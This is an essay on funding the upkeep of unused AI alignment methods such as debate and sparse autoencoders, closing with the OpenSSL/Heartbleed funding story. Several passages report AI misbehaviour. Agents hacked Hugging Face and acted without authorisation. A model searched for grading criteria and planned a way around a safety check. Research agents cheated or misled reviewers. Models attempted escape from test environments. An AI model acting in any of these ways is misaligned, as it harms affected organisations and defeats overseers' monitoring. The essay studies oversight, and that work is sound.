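# Who should pay to maintain AI alignment methods that no developer uses

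## What is a dormant alignment method, and what does its upkeep involve?

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check whether they do. The field has produced many techniques, and the companies that train the most capable models use some of them. Others were published with results and some code but not adopted. After publication, the researchers typically move to other projects, newer models replace the ones in the experiments, and the code stops running on current software. This matters little until somebody wants one of these techniques quickly. The question is who should pay to keep them working before that happens, when by definition they have no customers.

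Demand for alignment methods can rise quickly after a failure. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a race among AI companies to understand the models they had built. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that building these models is closer to growing something than to designing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists what the company had added to its next model since the incident, including training to respect safety restrictions and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. A company in that position will use whatever methods it can get working in weeks.

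Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue for keeping alignment methods in reserve, using resistance to shutdown as their example. It is unclear whether current training will produce AI systems that resist being switched off. If it does, developers would gain a lot from being able to switch to a training approach that makes such resistance less likely.

### Terms

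An *alignment method* is a technique for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, or for checking whether it does. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A *dormant method* is one that researchers have published and tested but no frontier developer currently uses on its deployed models. *Upkeep* is the recurring work that keeps a dormant method usable. It includes *porting*, or adapting the code and procedure to a new model architecture or training process, and *revalidation*, or retesting on current models whether the method still does what its inventors claimed.

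*Activation time* is how long it takes to put a maintained method to use on a current model. *Rebuild time* is how long the same job takes starting from old papers and unmaintained code. The difference between them is the time that paying for upkeep saves.

Funders can pay for upkeep through *push funding*, which covers the work whatever its outcome (such as a grant), or *pull funding*, which pays for a result (such as a prize, a purchase commitment, or a period of exclusive sales). An *availability payment* is a recurring fee for keeping something ready, whether or not anyone uses it. All of these are vulnerable to *free riding*, because published methods are open to everyone and each developer can wait for someone else to pay.

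### Three kinds of dormant method

Some dormant methods were never adopted, or even tried at full scale, by a frontier developer, so there is little evidence about whether they work on the most capable models. Part of the money spent on such a method has to go to a first serious test, because otherwise the payer may be preserving something worthless.

Some dormant methods were dropped after a developer assigned staff to them and compared them with alternatives. Anyone paying to maintain such a method starts with evidence against it, and needs a reason to think that evidence will stop applying, such as a known defect that looks fixable. Without one, it is probably more sensible to pay for a good record of what went wrong and what would justify trying again.

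Superseded methods, which have lost out to something that does the same job better, seem to have the weakest claim to upkeep, except when they fail under different conditions from their replacements. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all ten fail together one time in ten billion, but if their failures coincide perfectly, the ten are no safer than one. They also tentatively compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways of failing, and found that many failure conditions are common to several techniques. An inferior method with unusual weaknesses can therefore be worth more as a second line of defence than a better method that shares its weaknesses with the other methods.

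### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, started from the problem that people cannot reward good answers to questions that are too hard for them to judge. They proposed a game in which two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and the system learns by playing against itself.

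Debate relies on the hope that lies are easier to refute than the truth. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who checks answers directly can settle questions in the class NP, roughly those whose answers come with a proof short enough to check. The same judge listening to two perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger. Intuitively, the debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single step, and the judge has to check only that step. The paper acknowledged that whether people and real models behave this way is an empirical question. In its very small experiment, two agents competed to convince a program that had to classify images of handwritten digits from a handful of pixels. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2%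 to 85.2% with four.

Early tests of debate with human judges gave mixed results. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues ran debates of one or two turns on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and found no significant gain in the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used the same questions, with debaters who quoted evidence from the story, and found a gain. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the explanations offered for the difference: the later debates ran until the judge chose to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could not read the story at all. It also trained language models to win debates, which is closer to the original proposal, and judges became more accurate.

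In all these story experiments the debaters know something that the judge does not. Supervising a very capable AI is a different problem, because the judge may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge lacks ability rather than information, found smaller gains from debate over *consultancy*, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. The paper tested whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of which answers are correct than consultancy or the bare answer does, and found that debate helps in domains where the right answer is verifiable. It explicitly did not test the broader argument, sketched by other researchers in 2025, that debate training could support a full case for a system's honesty. *Humans Correct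 Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), published in October, gives its result in its title. The two findings are in tension. If only human judges benefit, a developer must pay people to read debates, when it might have hoped to use a cheap model.

In the October paper's debate protocol, two debaters each defend an assigned statement for three rounds, may not concede, and face a verdict at the end. A developer running it would need six arguments and a judgment for every question, whereas ordinary training needs one answer and one score. The developer would also need a judge, human or machine, whose verdicts it has reason to trust on hard questions. Fitting debate into the training process is harder. Dung and Mai point out that debate assumes a system acquires its abilities and its alignment together in a single process, but today's models learn most of their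 abilities in *pretraining*, on large bodies of text, and developers adjust their behaviour afterwards. Adapting debate to current practice would therefore take research as well as engineering.

Debate is probably an example of a dormant method that no developer ever adopted, since published research was still testing its preconditions in 2026. Outsiders cannot be certain, because frontier developers publish little about how they train their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its account of the training process describes what follows pretraining only as "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". Any funder who wants to pay only for dormant methods will therefore need developers to disclose which ones they use.

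### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Many of these entries, called *features* or *latents*, match something a person can name, such as a question mark or the concept of deception.

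In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained why they were giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious tasks later, they should already be useful for something now. They tested this by trying to detect users with harmful intent, including users who disguise it with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Working on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, they used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 for a harder test with different data and unfamiliar jailbreaks. They compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's raw activations.

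On a scale where 1.0 means complete separation of harmful from harmless prompts, the linear probe scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the harder test. A detector using one SAE feature could not even fit the training data. Detectors using around twenty features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the harder test, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also lost information, as a probe on their reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the harder test than a probe on the originals. The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. The team used a question-mark feature to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions, and cleaning the data improved the linear probe too.

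The decision did not rest on the experiment alone. Sam Marks, of Anthropic, objected that even a flawless SAE might not beat a linear probe on this task, so the result bears more on interpretability in general than on SAEs. Marks seems right. The DeepMind side replied that it had also considered failures in other groups' work on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and a shortage of successes that were not contrived. Smith and colleagues kept using SAEs to explore puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the research if its core problems became tractable.

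Later work makes it hard to call SAEs dormant. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attributed the release to a surge of recent work using SAEs. In spring 2026 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it had trained an SAE on the model and used it to monitor the later stages of training. It selected features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task) and flagged transcripts where one was unusually active. In one flagged episode, the model searched files for the grading criteria while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. Anthropic had not run this kind of monitoring at such a scale before.

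In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that turns an activation directly into readable text. By September, the model internals section of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 relied on that tool and did not mention SAEs. One developer has made SAE research a lower priority while still releasing SAEs, and Anthropic may be replacing the method a few months after its largest use. SAEs are best treated as a method that is becoming dormant.

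A superseded method can keep some value. The Mythos Preview card warned that an earlier text-producing tool may invent details. In one episode, the model planned a way around a safety check. SAE features for secrecy and policy violation were active, while the text explanations indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic considered these findings compatible because the features tracked the evasion and the text showed how the model framed it. An investigator with only one of the tools would have missed either the evasion or the model's framing of it.

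### The tasks of upkeep

The most routine task is keeping software running. Research code depends on other people's libraries, which can change in ways that break it, and on hosted files and demonstrations that someone has to keep online. Supporting material also moves to newer tools. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentioned that the exercises in ARENA, a training course, would switch from the 2024 tools to the new ones.

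Porting is harder because models change in ways that a method's inventors did not foresee. The DeepMind probes worked best at layer 20 of one model, and nearly as well when they read only the marker that closes the user's turn. Anyone porting them to another model has to find both locations again. Larger changes are possible. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, discusses a new technique called recurrent depth in OpenAI's latest flagship. If, as the name suggests, the model passes through some of its layers repeatedly, then someone porting a method that reads "layer 20" would first have to decide which pass to read. Porting debate means adding a game between two agents to a training process that never had one.

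Some methods have parts that are specific to one model's weights, and these need retraining for every new model. SAEs are a clear example. Gemma Scope 2 covers five model sizes, each in a base and a chat version, with separate SAEs for every layer. Adapting existing SAEs can reduce this work. Smith and colleagues found that adapting them to chat data did about as well on their task as training new ones from scratch. This shortcut works between versions of one model, but their experiment doesn't show that it would carry over to a new architecture. Debate would also need new trained debaters and AI judges for each new generation of models, because these are models too.

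Revalidation is the task most likely to fail unnoticed, because a method can pass its old tests and still be useless. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs on trained language models with SAEs on models with random weights, and in many settings the usual quality scores were similar. A random model has learned nothing for an SAE to find, so a good score alone proves little, and the paper recommends making the random comparison routine. The DeepMind work adds a second control, the simplest rival method on the same task. Revalidating debate requires keeping the protocol fixed, because changing the length of debates or what the judge may read was apparently enough to turn a null result into a positive one. It must also be repeated as models improve, because the gap between debater and judge is what is being tested.

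Documentation means writing down the choices that decided the outcome, and published papers often leave some out. The DeepMind post, a collection of notes that the team did not think suitable for a paper, still has a "TODO" where it should describe the SAEs' training data. Anyone repeating the work in five years would want that description. They would also want to know why the team stopped and what would change its mind, which the post does explain.

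Finally, upkeep needs people who are skilled in the method. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which presents a newer tool, acknowledges that SAE outputs are complex objects that trained researchers need to interpret carefully. Such researchers move on when their field does. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described how his DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to work that it can check against concrete safety tasks. The team had good reasons, and the skills overlap, but practice with a particular method fades once nobody's job includes it, and documentation only partly makes up for that.

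### Which tasks need a developer's own model

Outsiders can do much of this work on *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and modify. The rest requires access to the private model on which the method would eventually run.

| Task | On open-weight models | Only with the developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping software running | Nearly all of it | Connecting it to in-house training systems |
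| Porting | Adapting to published architectures | Adapting to unpublished design changes |
| Retraining model-specific parts | Developing and testing the recipe | Producing the parts themselves |
| Revalidation | Showing that the method still works on similar models | Showing that it works on the deployed one |
| Documentation | Procedures, code and public results | Internal results and reasons for dropping a method |
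| Retaining people | Regular practice | Familiarity with the developer's systems |

Work on an SAE requires the model's activations, which an outsider cannot get without the weights. But an outsider can stage debates through a private model's ordinary paid interface to test whether judges improve. Training the model by debate, however, requires control over its weights.

How well an open-weight model stands in for a private one is uncertain. Anthropic analysed several early versions of Mythos Preview and warned that the behaviours it found might not fully represent the final version. If versions of the same model can differ in this way, a result from another company's smaller model is an even weaker guide. Work on open models can shorten activation time a great deal, but it cannot remove the last stage, which only the developer or someone it gives access to can carry out.

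### What upkeep costs

Few figures exist for the cost of upkeep itself. The closest are for building a method's parts, which give an idea of what rebuilding would cost. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, which it compared to a million copies of English Wikipedia. These figures exclude salaries and later maintenance.

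The 15% figure doesn't apply to every new model, because Gemma Scope was a public resource for researchers with many different questions and so contained a very large number of SAEs. For its monitoring of Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained one SAE on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. A payer who wants the full set for each new generation of models faces a recurring bill in the range of Google DeepMind's. If the payer only needs to be able to switch on a monitor for a few known concepts, computing should cost a small fraction of that, and the larger expense is likely to be the salaries of people who can interpret the monitor's output.

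## When is it worth paying to keep a dormant method?

The alternative to upkeep is to stop paying and rebuild the method from its papers if a developer ever wants it. Which is cheaper depends on how likely that day is and how much the delay would cost. Upkeep is worth paying for in a given year when

*c* < *h* × (*q* × *D* × *L* + *R* − *A*)

- *c* is the cost of a year's upkeep.
- *h* is the chance, in any one year, that a developer needs the method.
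- *q* is the chance that the method works when the developer tries it.
- *D* is the number of months saved, meaning rebuild time minus activation time.
- *L* is the loss from each month of delay.
- *R* is the cost of rebuilding the method, and *A* is the cost of activating a maintained one.

Saving time only matters if the method works, so *q* multiplies *D* × *L*. It doesn't multiply *R* − *A*, because a developer has to pay to get the method running before finding out whether it works. The cost of running the method afterwards is left out because it is the same for a maintained method and a rebuilt one, but it can still be large enough to put a developer off. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

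### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that a developer needs the method (*h* = 0.1), and a one in five chance that it works (*q* = 0.2). Upkeep saves five months (*D* = 5), and each month of delay costs $50 million (*L*). A rebuild costs $3 million (*R*), activation costs $0.5 million (*A*), and upkeep costs $1 million a year (*c*).

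The expected saving from less delay is 0.2 × 5 × $50 million, or $50 million. The saving on rebuilding adds $2.5 million. Multiplying the $52.5 million total by the one in ten chance of needing the method gives $5.25 million a year, about five times the cost of upkeep.

Nearly all of that value comes from the delay. Nobody has measured *h*, *q* or *L* for any real method, but the conclusion holds even if one of them is far off. With the other figures unchanged, upkeep still breaks even if *h* is just under 2% a year, if *q* is 3%, or if *L* is $7.5 million a month.

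This doesn't justify maintaining every method, because *h* is the chance that a developer needs one particular method. If about one serious failure a year leads a developer to seek help, and ten methods are equally likely to be the one it needs, then *h* is 0.1 for each. With a hundred methods, *h* falls to 0.01 and each is worth $525,000 a year, so none justifies $1 million of upkeep.

### Why a single firm declines

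The $5.25 million is the combined value to everyone. A single developer that bears a tenth of the loss from delay and would pay for the rebuild itself would save $5 million on delay and $2.5 million on rebuilding, which at *h* = 0.1 is worth $0.75 million a year. Upkeep costs $1 million, so the developer is right, on its own accounts, to decline.

The remaining nine tenths of the loss falls on people with no say in that firm's budget. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those organisations would have gained from a method that prevented the activity, but none of them could have maintained one.

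A firm with more at stake might still not pay. If it bore a fifth of the loss, upkeep would be worth $1.25 million a year to it, so it would pay if nobody else did. But if a rival paid and published the results, the firm would get the same $1.25 million benefit for free, compared with a net gain of $0.25 million if it paid for upkeep itself. Each firm in this position does best by waiting for another to pay, so they may all wait. This is ordinary free riding, and it can happen even if no firm is careless about safety.

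Academic researchers could do much of the work on open-weight models, but their careers give them little reason to. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers who wrote two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to grade papers that AI agents had written on the same questions. The review scored originality and significance separately, and the graders complained that the agents' work built mainly on earlier research and had too little to justify it over comparable studies. A report that a method from 2018 still works on this year's models would invite both complaints.

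Even original work is hard to publish. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS reviewed the same papers twice and found that a second review would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. A young researcher who needs publications has better options than maintaining old methods. Retests with surprising results do get attention, as the comparison of SAEs on trained and random networks did. But maintenance mostly produces routine confirmation that a method still works, which earns very little credit.

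### Would a maintained method have been ready in 2026?

The rule gives every month saved the same value. But a developer that stops training to fix a problem has a deadline, and a method that becomes ready after training restarts may come too late for that model. Developers faced several such deadlines in 2026.

Most of the pauses concerned *reinforcement learning* (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this pause and an earlier freeze, in April, on all changes to its production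 environments. OpenAI stopped again in September for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In November Anthropic announced the longest delay of the year, described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

| When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
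|---|---|---|
| April | Changes to Anthropic's production RL environments | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI's RL on models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI's RL and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |
| November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January |

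A method that takes one month to activate and six months to rebuild has a *D* of 5, as in the example. Even with perfect upkeep, it would not have been ready before either of OpenAI's pauses ended. It would have been ready during Anthropic's winter delay, but only if somebody had maintained it. In that case, upkeep would have determined whether the next model got the method at all, which could be worth more than avoiding five months of delay.

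So activation time probably matters more than the rule implies. Cutting it from a month to a week could be worth more than any other improvement to a dormant method. A payer should want evidence of the shorter time from practice runs, like the drills that keepers of emergency stocks hold.

The pauses also bear on *h*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six safety problems between 21 July and 28 September, involving models from four developers. Demand for safety work was clearly high, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, in its own account of its pauses, mentions reviving an alignment method that it had not been using. OpenAI isolated its research systems, widened its monitoring and applied its "core alignment techniques" at more stages of training. Anthropic built a new classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, then adapted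 it for RL so that training would not reward models for evading it. During the April freeze, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults such as rewarding cheating.

One explanation is that a crisis mostly creates demand for security work and for more of what a company already does, in which case *h* is low for nearly every dormant method. Another is that no dormant method was ready enough for anyone to consider during a two-week pause. Both explanations fit the record. A payer should at least not count every incident as one in which a developer would have wanted a given method.

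Longer pauses would help methods that take longer to activate. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the winter delay was not a response to an incident and that the company would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory. But he also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Companies under this pressure are unlikely to wait half a year for a rebuild.

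### What AI research agents change

All of this assumes that rebuilding takes people many months. AI agents can now do some of that work in days.

The clearest case comes from ordinary software. In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, used AI agents to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner (2026) reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days for around $165,000. He thought three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner is not a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used. But the Rust version is in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer. He also republished a remark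 by Mitchell Hashimoto, another software developer, who concluded that a project like Bun can now move to almost any language in a week or two, which makes each language expendable.

The code for a typical alignment method is far smaller than Bun's. Suppose agents cut *D* from five months to one, *R* from $3 million to $0.3 million and *A* from $0.5 million to $0.1 million, while *h*, *q* and *L* stay the same. These new numbers are invented, like the first set.

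| Yearly value of upkeep | To everyone together | To one firm bearing a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding by people | $5.25m | $0.75m |
| Rebuilding by agents | $1.02m | $0.12m |

At the old price of $1 million a year, upkeep is now barely worth its cost, even to everyone combined. But agents that can rebuild a method can also port it, so *c* should fall as well. If it fell tenfold, as *R* did, upkeep would cost $0.1 million and return ten times that, a better ratio of benefit to cost than before. Upkeep would then be worthwhile even for the single firm, and the free-riding problem would mostly disappear. To match the ratio in the first example, *c* would have to fall to about $0.19 million.

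Whether *c* falls that far depends on what the money is spent on. Agents should make it much cheaper to repair software and adapt code, but they don't obviously make it cheaper to employ people who understand a method or to retrain SAEs for each new model. Developers may also release models faster. UNN reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. More frequent releases would mean more porting and retesting, which would push *c* back up.

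### Agents that find new methods

Agents may also make some old methods unnecessary. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that look for training methods to correct a known fault in a model. The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, and gave each one a set of *benchmarks*, standard tests with a scoring procedure. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read a shared literature survey, propose methods and train a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time. The agents saw each other's scores.

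On all ten faults, the best method improved on the original model, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, the team also collected ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

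Cost is the more useful figure for a payer. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At $150 an hour, the $1 million of upkeep in the example pays for three or four people for a year. Running five agents for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, not counting the computers they use to train models.

In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. Sixty hours is well within even the 11-day pause. Where agents can do this, *D* is close to zero, and upkeep in the example is worth only the saving on rebuilding, about $20,000 a year.

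Another result counts against preserving particular methods. The team compared 30 runs in which agents started from a specific human idea with 30 runs in which they chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving agents a dormant method as a starting point may therefore add little, at least for faults that benchmarks already measure.

### What still takes months

The Bun translation worked because the project had an independent way to check it. Bun's tests are written in a different language from the program, so they could run unchanged on the new version, and they contain more than a million checks. The agents took shortcuts where they could. At one stage they replaced functions that would not compile with empty placeholders, and Sumner had to change the instructions for the reviewing agents. Even after passing the whole test suite, the rewrite had introduced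 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

Few alignment methods come with tests like that. Chen and colleagues relied on benchmarks, and they acknowledged that agents have nothing to aim at when a fault is new or was too rare in weaker models for anyone to have built a test. They deliberately left out problems where humans struggle to judge the answer, such as *scalable oversight*, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Debate is a scalable oversight method. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that agents had already outperformed human researchers on a related question, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that an automatic scorer could grade that work too. There is no such scorer for whether debate makes people's judgments of a superhuman system more accurate.

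The study by Kirgis and colleagues is a good guide to what happens without one. They gave an agent the research question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computers for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They also spent less than half of their model budget. A second run on one of the papers, with a different company's model and tools, failed in much the same way.

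Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and developers have released stronger models since. Checking an old method is also easier than original research. Still, this failure is dangerous for upkeep. An agent checking whether a dormant method works on a new model could run too small a test, find no effect and wrongly report that it doesn't work. The payer would then drop a useful method and never learn of the mistake.

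Some evidence also takes time to collect, however good the agents are. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their corrections survive extensive RL on other tasks, and they expect that harder faults may appear only when agents work for several days, which would make each experiment take much longer than 30 minutes. Human judges for debate experiments need to be recruited and trained. Nobody can test a method on a model that its developer has withdrawn, so a record of how the method performed across several generations of models cannot be recreated later.

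The agents may also be unavailable in a crisis. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, and later gave safety and alignment work priority for its new secure systems. But an agent has to run code to rebuild a method, so the rebuild could stall just when a developer wants it. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News. That is longer than OpenAI's September pause. Governments can also interrupt access. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he met Sumner to discuss the translation, the model used for it was unavailable because of US export controls.

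A developer could fall back on an older model or a competitor's. It would also have to consider whether to trust the rebuilt method, which might have to check the same kind of model that rebuilt it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and a few had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The agents did not try hard to hide it, though, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent might.

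### The case for letting methods lapse

There is a respectable argument for letting most dormant methods lapse. Upkeep takes time from the few people who could be inventing something better. Most methods that developers ignore are probably not very good, and an outsider who disagrees usually has less information than the developer. The pauses of 2026 didn't visibly create demand for any of these methods. For measurable faults, a team of agents can now find a working correction in about the time it takes to read the old papers and set up the old code. A maintained method that nobody has tried on a frontier model could even do harm if a developer took comfort from having it in reserve.

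This argument is strong for methods that correct measurable faults and weaker elsewhere. It also depends on good records and tests, which make cheap rebuilding possible but decay or disappear unless somebody pays to maintain them. The agents in the Chen study began with a written survey that gave each earlier method's objective, important design choices and step-by-step recipe. When the team removed the survey from one run on flattery, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. These were single runs, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the Bun case, which relied heavily on a detailed porting guide and an independent set of tests.

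A second reason to keep a written record is that agents tend to follow the most popular approach in the literature. For flattery, 98% of the methods they proposed belonged to one family, and for power-seeking, 95% did. Left to themselves, agents are unlikely to pick up a neglected method, which is what a developer will want when the popular approach has failed. Chen and colleagues pushed agents towards less familiar ideas by accepting only proposals that another model rated as novel, but the effects on behaviour were mixed.

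This suggests keeping an archive without paying for full upkeep. The archive would hold the tests, the data, a working copy of the code with the software it depended on, a recipe, and a note on why developers stopped using the method or never started. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an archive costs $0.1 million a year, and that agents would take one month longer to get the method working from the archive than to activate a maintained version, or three months longer without the archive. The archive then saves two months, worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 × $50 million, or $2 million a year. Adding full upkeep provides another $1.02 million of value for a further $0.9 million. On these numbers, the archive is clearly worth paying for, while full upkeep is a close call that depends on the method.

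### Choosing methods and retiring them

A payer with a limited budget could start by archiving every plausible method. It should then fully maintain the methods that agents could not rebuild within a likely pause. These are mostly methods that lack reliable benchmarks, depend on human judges or skilled interpreters, or need evidence that takes a long time to gather. By this test, debate is a better candidate than SAE monitoring, but it takes much longer to activate, so part of the money would have to go toward shortening that time.

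The payer can divide each candidate's yearly value under the rule by its upkeep cost, then fund the methods starting with the highest ratio until the money runs out. A method's value depends on which others are already funded. Suppose two methods address the same fault, each with a one in five chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is 36%, so the second adds 16 percentage points, and its value in the original example falls from $5.25 million to about $4.25 million. If they fail in the same circumstances, the second adds nothing. So before adding a method, the payer has to check for the shared failure conditions that Dung and Mai describe.

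The payer should repeat the calculation with each new generation of frontier models, or at least once a year, and stop full upkeep in any of these cases:

1. The method does no better than the simplest rival on two successive generations of models, in tests large enough to detect a useful difference. One bad result may only mean that somebody ported it badly.
2. Rebuilding from the archive has become nearly as fast as activation, and somebody has shown this by doing it.
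3. Another maintained method covers the same fault and fails in the same conditions.
4. A frontier developer adopts the method, and so has its own reasons to maintain it.

The standard of evidence for the first test should depend on the stakes. In the original example, wrongly dropping a method loses $4.25 million a year in expected value, while keeping a useless one wastes $1 million, so a payer should lean towards keeping it. If agents do the rebuilding and the archive is good, dropping a method from full upkeep loses very little, so the payer should lean towards dropping it. In both cases, a person who knows the method should check a negative result before anyone acts on it, because the agents in the Kirgis study readily mistook a weak test for a finding. A retired method then moves to the archive, with a note of the reasons.

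## What did Heartbleed show about paying for the upkeep of software?

Open-source software has the same free-riding problem as published alignment methods. Companies, governments and maintainers have tried to solve it in several ways, and some of the best-known attempts followed Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in April 2014.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts internet traffic, and in 2014 a large share of the world's websites relied on it. Its heartbeat feature let one computer check that another was still connected by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request included the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive that byte plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include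 passwords or the private keys that protected the site. The flaw, which its discoverers named Heartbleed, had been in released versions for two years.

OpenSSL had one employee at the time. Millman reported in *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* that the project relied on support contracts, which started at $20,000 a year, and that donations normally added about $2,000. After the disclosure, donations came to about $9,000, mostly from individuals. Steve Marquess, president of the OpenSSL Software Foundation, wanted at least six people who could maintain the code without also having to seek commercial work. He was angriest with the large companies that built OpenSSL into products they sold and then asked the project for free advice.

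Soon afterwards, on 24 April, the Linux Foundation (2014), a nonprofit consortium that supports shared software projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which it described as a "multi-million dollar" project. Twelve technology companies backed it from the start, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. A steering group made up mainly of the funders chose which projects to support, with advice from a board of outside experts. A month later the Linux Foundation named the first recipients: OpenSSL, a separate team to audit its code, and OpenSSH and NTP, two other projects that much of the internet depends on. It said it wanted to find needy projects before the next crisis.

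The initiative paid for two people to work full-time on OpenSSL for three years, and for the audit. In 2023, OpenSSL said it was grateful but had known that the money and the funding model would be a "short-term interim measure". It had also tried contracts to build particular features, but these did not bring in reliable revenue. Its corporate sponsors helped pay for equipment, but their money wasn't sufficient or stable enough to hire anyone.

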